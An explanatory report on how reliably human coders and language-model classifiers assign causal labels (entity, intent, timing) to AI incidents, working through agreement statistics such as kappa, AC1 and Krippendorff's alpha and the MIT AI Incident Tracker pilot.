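# How reliably human coders classify the causes of AI incidents

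## The causal labels and how incidents receive them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or a near miss. For example, a chatbot might give a customer false advice, or a fraudster might clone a relative's voice. Several public databases collect these events, mostly from news coverage, so that researchers and policymakers can look for patterns. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), one of them, the AI Incident Database, had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026.

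Finding patterns in 1,600 events requires sorting them. A causal label is a category that records what brought an incident about: whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was expected, and whether it arose before or after the system went into use. A coder reads the record of each case and assigns the labels. Counting the labels then produces claims such as "about half of all incidents are intentional". Such a claim is of little use if a second coder, with the same reports and definitions, would have labelled many of the cases differently.

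### From news report to database entry

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot on Air Canada's website gave him wrong information about the airline's reduced bereavement fares, he overpaid, and the airline refused him a refund. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, the airline argued that the law should treat its chatbot as distinct from the company and answerable for what it told customers. The tribunal disagreed and ruled in Moffatt's favour.

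News outlets covered the ruling in 2024, and the database works from that coverage. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the current procedure, which is newer than the Air Canada entry but keeps the older core distinctions. Any member of the public can submit an article, entering its text, author and date. Each submitted article is a "report". An editor then decides whether the report belongs to an event already in the database or needs a new incident ID, which is the database's own short account of an event. Many reports can share one ID.

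Before creating an ID, the editor checks that there is a specific event and a real or narrowly avoided harm. The editor also applies a but-for test, excluding the case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output or omission. The editor therefore makes a causal judgment before any causal label is assigned, though it is a weak one. Atherton and McGregor warn that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible, or even defective.

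The editor next writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. Editors usually leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description, and they do not try to settle every disputed fact in the articles.

This case became *Incident 639* in the AI Incident Database, edited by Daniel Atherton and dated 11 November 2022. According to its description, the tribunal "reportedly" ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, and it called the error negligent misrepresentation. The entry's six reports are five news stories about the ruling and a 2025 article about Lloyd's of London insuring companies against AI malfunctions. The entry also lists the chatbot among its own developers and deployers, which Atherton and McGregor now advise editors to avoid.

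The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news and generates entries automatically. Its entry on the same event, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), describes the ruling as confirming a direct link between the system's "malfunction" and the passenger's loss. Atherton's description does not mention a malfunction. Both entries mention that the tribunal held the airline responsible, but a coder who had only the OECD text would start out more inclined to blame the system.

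### From database entry to causal label

The editor does not assign the causal labels. A large language model chose the three for Incident 639, which appear under the heading "Machine-Classified" and give the entity as AI, the intent as unintentional and the timing as post-deployment.

Simon Mylius built the classifier, and the company Arcola AI runs it for the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a public site that turns the database into charts. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool takes all the raw reports under an incident and makes two calls to a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first call, the model summarises the incident, identifies the harms, and assigns the causal labels and a risk category. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm. The tool stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating for each incident so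 that a person can later trace mistakes.

The second call gets only structured information about the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles led to misclassified severity. The causal labels come from the first call, in which the model reads the original articles, so commentary could still affect them. Two of the Air Canada headlines, for example, describe the chatbot as lying, which taken literally would make the error intentional. The model still labelled it unintentional, but a human coder working from the same articles has to disregard the same wording.

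At this stage, people mainly check the labels. The tracker's staff have used spot-checks to find errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also describes a small pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents. They worked separately, using only the raw reports and the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each incident, which was used to score the models. If two careful people often disagree before such a discussion, the consensus labels are less reliable too, so the reliability of human coders matters even where a model does nearly all the labelling.

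### The MIT Causal Taxonomy

The three labels on Incident 639 come from the Causal Taxonomy of AI Risks, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The taxonomy has three dimensions with three options each, and a coder must choose exactly one option per dimension.

| Dimension | Option | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
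| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk arises from human-AI interaction and not from either one alone, or the causing entity is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The description does not make the intentionality clear |
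| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment of the AI |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment of the AI model |
| | Other | The risk spans both phases, or the description gives no clear time |

Every definition in the table is about a "risk". Slattery and colleagues built the scheme to organize 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier documents. Most of these risks were general statements about what AI might do. Their rule was to code each risk as its authors had presented it, without inferring an intent they had not stated. One reviewer coded each risk and took doubtful ones to the team.

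They adopted an older scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited, and defined its categories well enough to use. They cite it by its 2016 date. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified the ways an AI system might become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning that the system modified itself). Two stages and four causes make eight pathways. Most of the examples are about the future, and some are exotic, such as a cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for a machine's friendliness. Yampolskiy wrote that most of the problems could go in several categories and that he had put each where it was most likely to occur.

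Slattery and colleagues tested the grid on a sample of their risks over three rounds, changing it where risks did not fit. They kept the timing dimension but split the single list of causes into two questions, who caused the risk and whether the outcome was expected. A coder can now record a human mistake and a deliberate human act as the same entity with different intent. They also removed the separate category for the environment and added "Other" to all three dimensions.

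Mylius only later applied the scheme to events that had already happened, which changed the coder's job. Whoever writes a risk statement decides what the cause is, and the coder only has to read it, but an incident has a cause whether or not any journalist discovered it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of real incidents among its unresolved questions. The definitions shown in the AI Incident Database still refer to the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk", and in the Air Canada case it is not obvious whose presentation should count. The airline presented the chatbot as the responsible party. The tribunal held the airline responsible, but a ruling on liability does not settle which of them "caused" the error in the taxonomy's sense.

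The totals also differ between risks and incidents. Among the coded risks, 42% had AI as the entity, 38% had humans, and about a fifth had "Other". Of the 988 incidents with an entity label on the database's taxonomy page, 699 (71%) have AI, 281 (28%) have humans, and 8 (under 1%) have "Other". Perhaps real events are more clear-cut than forecasts, or the classifier may use "Other" too rarely. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

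### Labels for causes and labels for harms

The MIT scheme is one of three that the AI Incident Database now applies, and the outside groups that contribute the schemes are responsible for them. Sidhu and colleagues divide the schemes into those that record why an incident happened and those that record what harm it did. Incident 639's three causal labels are of the first kind, and its label "false or misleading information", from a companion MIT scheme called the Domain Taxonomy, is of the second.

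The CSET taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its first version was a broad questionnaire. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes its fields, which cover harm type, severity, affected groups and a short list of causal factors. The second version, confusingly named CSETv1, concentrates on harm. Under this version, an event counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue that coders can link directly to an AI system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review.

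Pittaras and McGregor's own scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), classifies technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, then how it worked, then what probably went wrong inside it, such as bias in its training data. News articles seldom include the technical failure, so annotators infer it from similar incidents and expert knowledge, and they record how sure they are. By November 2022 they had annotated 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at that time.

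The division between causes and harms is useful, but the two overlap. One of the seven MIT domains is "Malicious actors & misuse", and a coder who puts a case there has largely decided that somebody acted intentionally. The definition of "false or misleading information" covers systems that produce it "inadvertently". A coder who classifies the harm first can therefore settle the question of intent before considering it separately.

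### Reliability and validity

Suppose two coders read the six Air Canada reports separately and both choose AI as the entity. Their coding is reliable in this case because they chose the same label using the same evidence and definitions. Now suppose, though nothing in the reports suggests it, that an internal memo later showed that an employee had typed an outdated fare rule into the text the chatbot was set up to repeat. Human would then have been the better label. The coders' label would be reliable but not valid, meaning that it didn't match what actually happened.

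High agreement between coders does not prove that their labels are true. But when a scheme allows only one option per dimension, at most one of two coders who choose different options can be right, so frequent disagreement limits how accurate the labels can be on average. Agreement is also easier to measure than validity. Researchers need only the reports and a second coder to measure agreement, but to measure validity they need an independent account of the cause, which is not public for most AI incidents.

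### What depends on the labels

The summary page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* gives two headline findings based on causal labels: about half of all reported incidents are intentional, and only 2% are pre-deployment. Another page shows that the intentional share and the share attributed to humans have both risen every year since 2021.

According to the June 2026 update, publications that have used the tracker's outputs to report on incident trends include Time magazine and the *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), the flagship publication of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). This year's report covers harmful information and its effects on humanitarian work, where it matters a good deal whether falsehoods come from people who mean to deceive or from systems that make errors.

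Slattery and colleagues want regulators to use causal categories too. They suggest training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for those that come from AI systems. Their proposal is about their catalogue of risks, but the same reasoning easily applies to incidents, where changing the label changes the remedy. Coding Moffatt's overpayment as AI-caused would point to a need for better chatbots, while coding it as human-caused would point to how airlines check what they publish.

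The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative and to validate them with further analysis, partly because of the classifier and partly because reports are submitted voluntarily and vary in quality. Atherton told TIME that the growth in incidents partly reflects closer media attention to AI. A rising share of intentional incidents could come from more fraud, more articles about fraud, or coders applying the "intentional" label more readily.

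## How agreement between coders is measured

An agreement study needs a set of incidents, written definitions and at least two coders. The coders work separately because those who discuss a case usually end up with the same label, even if the definition is vague. The content analyst Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that settling doubts by consensus gives "deceptively higher" agreement, which no longer shows whether other people could reproduce the labels. Krippendorff distinguishes this replicability from stability, which means that one coder gives the same labels a second time.

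### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two coders label 100 incidents as intentional or unintentional, with these results:

| | Coder B: intentional | Coder B: unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: intentional | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder A: unintentional | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of incidents to which the coders gave the same label. Here it is (40 + 40)/100, or 80%.

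Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Two coders choosing at random between two options would agree on about half the incidents, and with three options, as in the MIT taxonomy, they would agree on about a third. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the others. For both reasons, they advise against comparing raw agreement percentages from different studies.

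In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

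Cohen's Pe is the share of cases on which the coders would agree if each kept using the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. In the table, each coder calls half the incidents intentional. They would both say "intentional" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say "unintentional" in another 25%, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses, chance agreement has to be calculated from a model of how people would label cases if they knew nothing about them, and more than one model is possible. An older coefficient called S treats all labels as equally likely. Scott's pi uses the rate of each label across both coders combined. S, pi and kappa all give 0.60 for the table above, because both coders use both labels equally often. In a less balanced example from Artstein and Poesio, with 70% agreement, S is 0.40, pi is 0.34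 and kappa is 0.35.

Cohen's choice can raise kappa when the coders' totals differ. Suppose coder A chose "intentional" in all 20 disagreements. Coder A would then have marked 60 incidents as intentional and coder B only 40. Percent agreement would still be 80%, but Pe would fall to 0.48 and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.62, even though the coders now report quite different shares of intentional incidents. It therefore helps to check each coder's totals alongside kappa.

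### When nearly every case gets the same label

On the MIT tracker, only 2% of incidents are pre-deployment. If two coders each mark 3 of 100 incidents as pre-deployment, with no overlap, they disagree on those 6 incidents and agree that the other 94 are post-deployment, so percent agreement is 94%.

By chance, the two coders would both say "post-deployment" in 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of cases and "pre-deployment" in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%. Expected chance agreement (Pe) is therefore 0.9418, slightly more than their actual agreement of 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418)/(1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03.

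Kappa falls to 0 when one coder never uses the rare label, even if the two coders almost always agree. If coder A marks all 100 incidents as post-deployment and coder B marks 97 that way, observed and expected agreement are both 97%, so kappa is 0. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators checked samples of an automated system's output, and kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator had chosen the dominant answer throughout. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was again 0.00.

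The same rate of agreement can produce very different kappas for the three MIT causal labels. Suppose two coders each labelled about half the incidents as intentional, 71% as having AI as the entity and 2% as pre-deployment, which are about the same shares as the tracker's classifier gives. If they agreed on 97% of cases for every label, kappa would be 0.94 for intent and 0.93 for entity but only 0.23 for timing.

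### Whether kappa or the data is at fault

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and disagree about whether it is a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) think it is, in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading and that researchers might do better to always use an alternative, AC1, which was 0.88.

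Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, kept the form of Cohen's equation and replaced Pe. Gwet's model divides the cases into easy ones, which coders label with certainty, and hard ones, for which they toss a coin. Chance agreement can then arise only on the hard cases, and coders agree on half of those. Nobody knows how many cases are hard, so Gwet estimated the share from how evenly the coders use the labels. For a two-way label the estimate is 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the coders put in one category. It is 1 when the labels divide evenly and close to 0 when nearly all cases get the same one. Half of it gives the new chance term:

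Pe = 2π(1 − π)

For the pre-deployment example, Pe is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058) = 0.94. The next table shows how measured agreement changes as the three incidents each coder labels pre-deployment start to overlap.

| Incidents both coders mark pre-deployment | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
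| 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three incidents are enough to move kappa across almost the whole range from chance to perfect agreement, while AC1 hardly changes. AC1 is steadier in small samples, and *Multi-Label Agreement* reports that simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues found it often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But AC1 is steady here partly because it is insensitive to whether the coders can identify a pre-deployment incident at all.

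Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make this objection in general form. They note that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent coders would be expected to *disagree*, and they find it strange to compare that with observed agreement. They also consider two coders who each rate 90% of cases positive and disagree as often as those totals allow. The coders still agree on 80% of cases, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. They think kappa's critics have exaggerated its problems, because any sensible measure has to account for how common each label is.

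Kraemer and colleagues gave a similar defence in 2002, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts. They argued that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are all much alike. On this view, the low kappa comes from the sample, because a hundred incidents with only a handful of pre-deployment cases contain very little evidence about whether coders can recognise such a case.

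The trial data from Zec and colleagues fit this defence of kappa better than their conclusion suggests. One evaluator found no community-randomised trials, another found 4 and the third found 6, so they did not agree on which trials belonged in the rare category. For a separate question about study design, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, so kappa was the better warning of unreliable coding on that question.

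But the best experimental evidence favours kappa's critics. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They resampled 9,950 pairs of ratings to assemble 384 rating sessions, then subtracted the agreement due to guessing from each session's total to get its "true" reliability. Plain percent agreement predicted this true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation. AC1 accounted for 72%, and kappa and Krippendorff's alpha (a related measure) for only 31% each. Kappa also underestimated true reliability by about 32 points on average.

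Much of that gap comes from how Zhao and colleagues defined the target. When they shifted the right answers from an even split to 99 to 1, kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55 because the bars were no harder to judge. This is a serious failure if the aim is to know how many labels coders reach by judgment and how many by guessing, but a measure that gives coders credit for the other 99 cases isn't much help in finding out whether they can pick out the one case in a hundred.

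Both aims are reasonable for AI incidents. In the pre-deployment example, the two coders would each report that 3% of incidents were pre-deployment, so the headline statistic would be perfectly reproducible. But a regulator who asked them which incidents to study would get two lists with no incidents in common. Researchers can expose this kind of disagreement by reporting agreement for each label separately, calculated as twice the number of cases that both coders gave the label, divided by the sum of their totals for it. That gives 97% for "post-deployment" (188/194) and 0% for "pre-deployment" (0/6). Publishing the full table of both coders' choices is better still, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

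### Ordered categories

Some labels come in order, such as harm severity from low to high. Ordinary kappa gives the same penalty to a coder who is one step away as to a coder at the opposite end of the scale. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, the credit for a pair of ratings is

w = 1 − (distance between the ratings/length of the scale)²

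On a four-point scale, an exact match scores 1, a one-step difference 0.89, a two-step difference 0.56 and a three-step difference 0. The researcher averages these scores to get a weighted Po, does the same for the pairs expected by chance to get a weighted Pe, and puts both into Cohen's formula.

Weighting disagreements by their size can change kappa substantially. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed a study in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, classified patient records as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed exactly on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (43%), which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.21, and were one category apart on another 64. With quadratic weights, kappa for the same classifications is 0.52.

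Merging neighbouring categories on an ordered scale also tends to raise kappa, according to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*. In the Winnipeg data, combining "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises it from 0.21 to 0.41. A weighted kappa is therefore not comparable with an unweighted one, nor is a kappa for four categories comparable with one for two.

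The weights also hide a difference in case counts. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the patients certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist called only 44 certain.

The values within each of the three MIT causal labels have no natural order, so weighted kappa does not suit them. For example, "Other" covers both mixed and unclear cases, and an unclear case isn't halfway between a human cause and an AI cause.

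### Several coders and missing labels

Cohen's original formula needs exactly two coders who have both labelled every case. In a large project, coders come and go, and some skip cases. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by working with disagreement:

α = 1 − Do/De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts with two people who each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six, so Do is 0.4. Together they used 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two of those 20 labels drawn at random without replacement would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6)/(20 × 19) = 0.442, which is De. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

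With more coders, the researcher compares every pair of labels on the same case and weights the pairs so that a case with many labels does not count too much. Another of Krippendorff's examples has four coders and 12 cases, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. One case has only one label, which drops out because it has no other label to pair with. The remaining 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743. If the categories are ordered, the researcher can measure how far apart two labels are instead of only whether they match, and alpha for the same data becomes 0.815.

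A missing label is different from "Other" in the MIT taxonomy. If one coder finds the intent unclear and chooses "Other" while another chooses "unintentional", alpha should count this as a disagreement. If the project records unclear cases as blanks, the calculation omits these disagreements and the score is too high. Like kappa, alpha can also be low when nearly every incident gets the same label, even if the coders almost always agree. In the pre-deployment example, both are about −0.03.

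### What counts as good agreement

Landis and Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa, and researchers still use them widely:

| Name of the band | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0.00 |

Landis and Koch called the divisions in their kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data. They gave no evidence that a study with "substantial" agreement leads to sound conclusions. The statistician Douglas Altman later adapted the scale, renaming the top two bands "good" and "very good", but his version is just as arbitrary.

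Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advises researchers to normally require an alpha of at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and not to rely on anything lower. The 0.80 figure goes back to his 1980 remark that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below that level. This at least relates the threshold to something a researcher might do with the labels, but the threshold is still a rule of thumb too.

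The choice of scale can decide how a study sounds. The two coders who agreed on 80 of 100 incidents had a kappa of 0.60. Landis and Koch would call that moderate, one hundredth short of substantial, while by Krippendorff's standard the labels are too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. (For this balanced example, alpha is practically the same as kappa.)

The choice of coefficient can also change how agreement is labeled. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, describes a pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder whose kappa was 0.565 and whose AC1 was 0.757. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first value counts as moderate agreement and the second as substantial. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, often much higher.

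What counts as good agreement depends on the use, according to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) tried to replace rules of thumb with something more specific. They simulated 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of error in a video-timing task, to see how much error went with each level of agreement. To do something similar for incidents, researchers would start with a claim, such as "half of incidents are intentional", and work out how much coders could disagree before the data no longer supported it. A claim about a small yearly change in that share would need much more reliable labels.

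### Small samples

All these scores are estimates from a sample of incidents, and the sample is often tiny. If two coders agree on 8 incidents out of 10, their agreement in the sample is 80%, but their agreement across the whole database could be very different. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed agreement, n is the number of incidents and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 agreements out of 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If coders apply the label to half the incidents, so that chance agreement is 50%, kappa ranges from −0.02 to 0.89. Ten incidents are therefore too few to distinguish chance agreement from almost perfect agreement. With 80 agreements out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%, and kappa ranges from 0.42 to 0.73.

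The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges the problem in its ten-incident pilot, where relabelling one incident can change percent agreement by ten points. The Wilson interval also assumes random sampling. If the researcher picked incidents because they were clear or interesting, the interval understates the true uncertainty.

Measuring agreement on rare labels takes far bigger samples. If 2% of incidents are pre-deployment, a random sample of ten has an 82% chance of containing none. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of coding software, suggests that a sample should be large enough for chance alone to produce five agreements on each label. That takes 20 incidents for a label that each coder gives to half the incidents, but 12,500 for a label each gives to 2%, which is several times as many as the AI Incident Database contains. Researchers who want to test such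 a rare label have to seek out likely cases and then account for that selection.

### Comparing a coder with a consensus label

The MIT pilot treated its reviewers' consensus labels as correct when scoring the language models, but it compared the reviewers only with each other. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Suppose each of two coders is right 85% of the time on a two-way label, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

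0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

The coders agree with each other 74.5% of the time, although each matches the truth 85% of the time. If their consensus equals the truth, a model that is also right 85% of the time will score 85% against it. The model will seem to beat the human baseline by more than ten points, although it is only as accurate as each coder. If the label divides the incidents evenly, kappa is 0.49 between the coders and 0.70 between the model and the consensus. Even a model that is right only 75% of the time would pass the 74.5% baseline, although it would make 25 mistakes per hundred incidents and each coder would make 15.

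This calculation assumes that the coders' consensus is correct, which is never entirely safe. Both coders are wrong on 2.25% of incidents, and because they agree on those, the errors remain in the answer key. They disagree on another 25.5%. If discussion always leads them to the right answer, the key is 97.75% correct, and an independent model that is right 85% of the time scores about 83% against it. But if the more stubborn coder wins, or discussion works no better than a coin toss, the key is only 85% correct. The model's score then drops to 74.5%, the same as the coders' agreement with each other. The model's apparent advantage therefore depends on how well the discussion went, which the score doesn't measure.

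The coders' own answers match the key closely because the coders wrote it. Their answers match wherever they agreed at the start and, on average, in half the cases they had to discuss. This gives an average match of about 87%, regardless of how the discussions turned out.

A fairer test would compare the model with each coder's original labels and average the two scores. If errors were independent, a model as accurate as the coders would then score 74.5%, the same as the human baseline. But errors are often not independent. For example, headlines about Air Canada's lying chatbot could mislead two coders and a model in the same way. Shared mistakes raise every score in this comparison, and averaging the labels of several coders does not remove them.

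## What agreement studies of AI incidents have found

While building the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues measured agreement on which documents to include. Two of them independently screened the same 23 articles for relevance and agreed on 21. They did not measure agreement on the causal labels, because only one person coded each risk. They acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably, and they want future tests to use coders from outside their team.

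Even that test would cover only written descriptions of risks. For real incidents, the most direct evidence on the three causal labels is a small pilot study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026.

### The MIT pilot

The organisers picked ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of the seven domains in the MIT Domain Taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common. This made the set varied, but unusual kinds of incident make up a larger share of it than of the database, so the reviewers' agreement on these ten may not apply to the rest of the database.

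Working separately, the two reviewers filled in a survey for each incident, covering five classification schemes.

| Scheme | What the reviewer decides | Ratings per incident | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of ten types of harm | 10 | 100 |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which tier of the European Union's AI law applies, from minimal to unacceptable risk | 1 | 10 |
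| Causal Taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | 3 | 30 |
| Domain | Which of 7 broad areas of risk the incident belongs to | 1 | 10 |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower areas it belongs to | 1 | 10 |

Weighted kappa between the reviewers was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level. The Landis and Koch scale, which the Initiative uses, rates these as fair and moderate agreement. The Initiative does not find the disagreement surprising. It suggests that the reviewers differed in experience, that the incident reports were incomplete, and that the schemes require judgment about matters such as severity and causality.

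The Initiative calculated only exact match for the causal labels, and it pooled entity, intent and timing into one score out of 30. Those 30 ratings contain less information than ratings of 30 separate incidents would, because a reviewer who misunderstands one incident can get two or three of its labels wrong at once.

### How a pooled score can hide weak labels

In a hypothetical example, if two reviewers agreed on the timing of all ten incidents but on the entity and the intent in only six each, they would have agreed on 22 of 30 labels, or 73%, which seems fairly high.

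The three labels behind that average would differ widely in reliability. If both reviewers used the entity labels at the same rates as the tracker's classifier (71% AI, 28% human), they would agree on about 58% of incidents by chance, so their 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.04. If each reviewer used "intentional" and "unintentional" equally often, the kappa for intent would be 0.20. Timing would have perfect agreement, but if all ten incidents were post-deployment, that would not show whether the reviewers could recognise a pre-deployment case.

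A program that always answered "AI, intentional, post-deployment", without reading the reports, would match the tracker's own labels for about 71% of incidents on entity, about half on intent and nearly all on timing. Its average agreement would also be about 73%.

A separate score for each label would expose the problem, though ten incidents are too few to measure it precisely.

### Did the language models beat the reviewers?

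The MIT AI Risk Initiative scored eight language models against the reviewers' consensus labels. Four were Anthropic models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The others were two Google models, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. On the causal labels, all eight matched the consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other. The Initiative says they did so "comfortably" and calls causal labeling the least difficult of the five classification tasks.

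If all eight models beat the human baseline by a comfortable margin, the reviewers must have disagreed on a fair number of the 30 labels, because no model can beat a perfect score. The models' lead may partly reflect how hard the reviewers found the task.

It is also doubtful that the models did better than the reviewers, because the Initiative compared the models with the consensus but the reviewers only with each other. If the invented pair who agreed on 22 of 30 labels settled each disagreement by adopting one reviewer's answer, each reviewer's original answers would match the consensus on an average of 26 labels. A model that matched the consensus on 24 labels would beat the baseline of 22 but still match fewer than the reviewers did on average.

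This comparison is lenient towards the models, so their failures are stronger evidence than their successes. On the EU AI Act risk level, four of the eight models had a negative weighted kappa, meaning agreement was worse than chance. On subdomains, the models that fell short missed by about one incident, a difference the Initiative rightly treats as noise.

The Initiative then tried to improve the EU AI Act results by revising the instructions. It had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes. But the retest used the same ten incidents that had shaped the clarifications, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new cases. The Initiative plans a larger study and says it will hold back a set of human-reviewed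 incidents for later checks.

The pilot also measured whether each model gave the same answer when run three times on the same incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five schemes. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was the least consistent, at 69%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake three times. The reviewers did not code the incidents a second time, so there is no comparable figure for humans.

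### Other agreement studies

Five other studies give agreement figures for AI incidents or for something close to them. The most similar to the MIT labelling is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,331 public incidents in which AI harmed or endangered someone under 18. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third public collection, AIAAIC. For each incident, coders recorded the kinds of harm and one "failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. They also flagged incidents where the reports did not confirm that the harm had fully happened.

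Two studies looked at technical failures. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), who work at Microsoft, sorted 156 serious incidents by root cause. The incidents were faults in a cloud service that runs AI models for customers. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of language-model systems into six classes. Thirty-six of the failures came from public records, and Bajaj built the other 14 from anonymised company cases.

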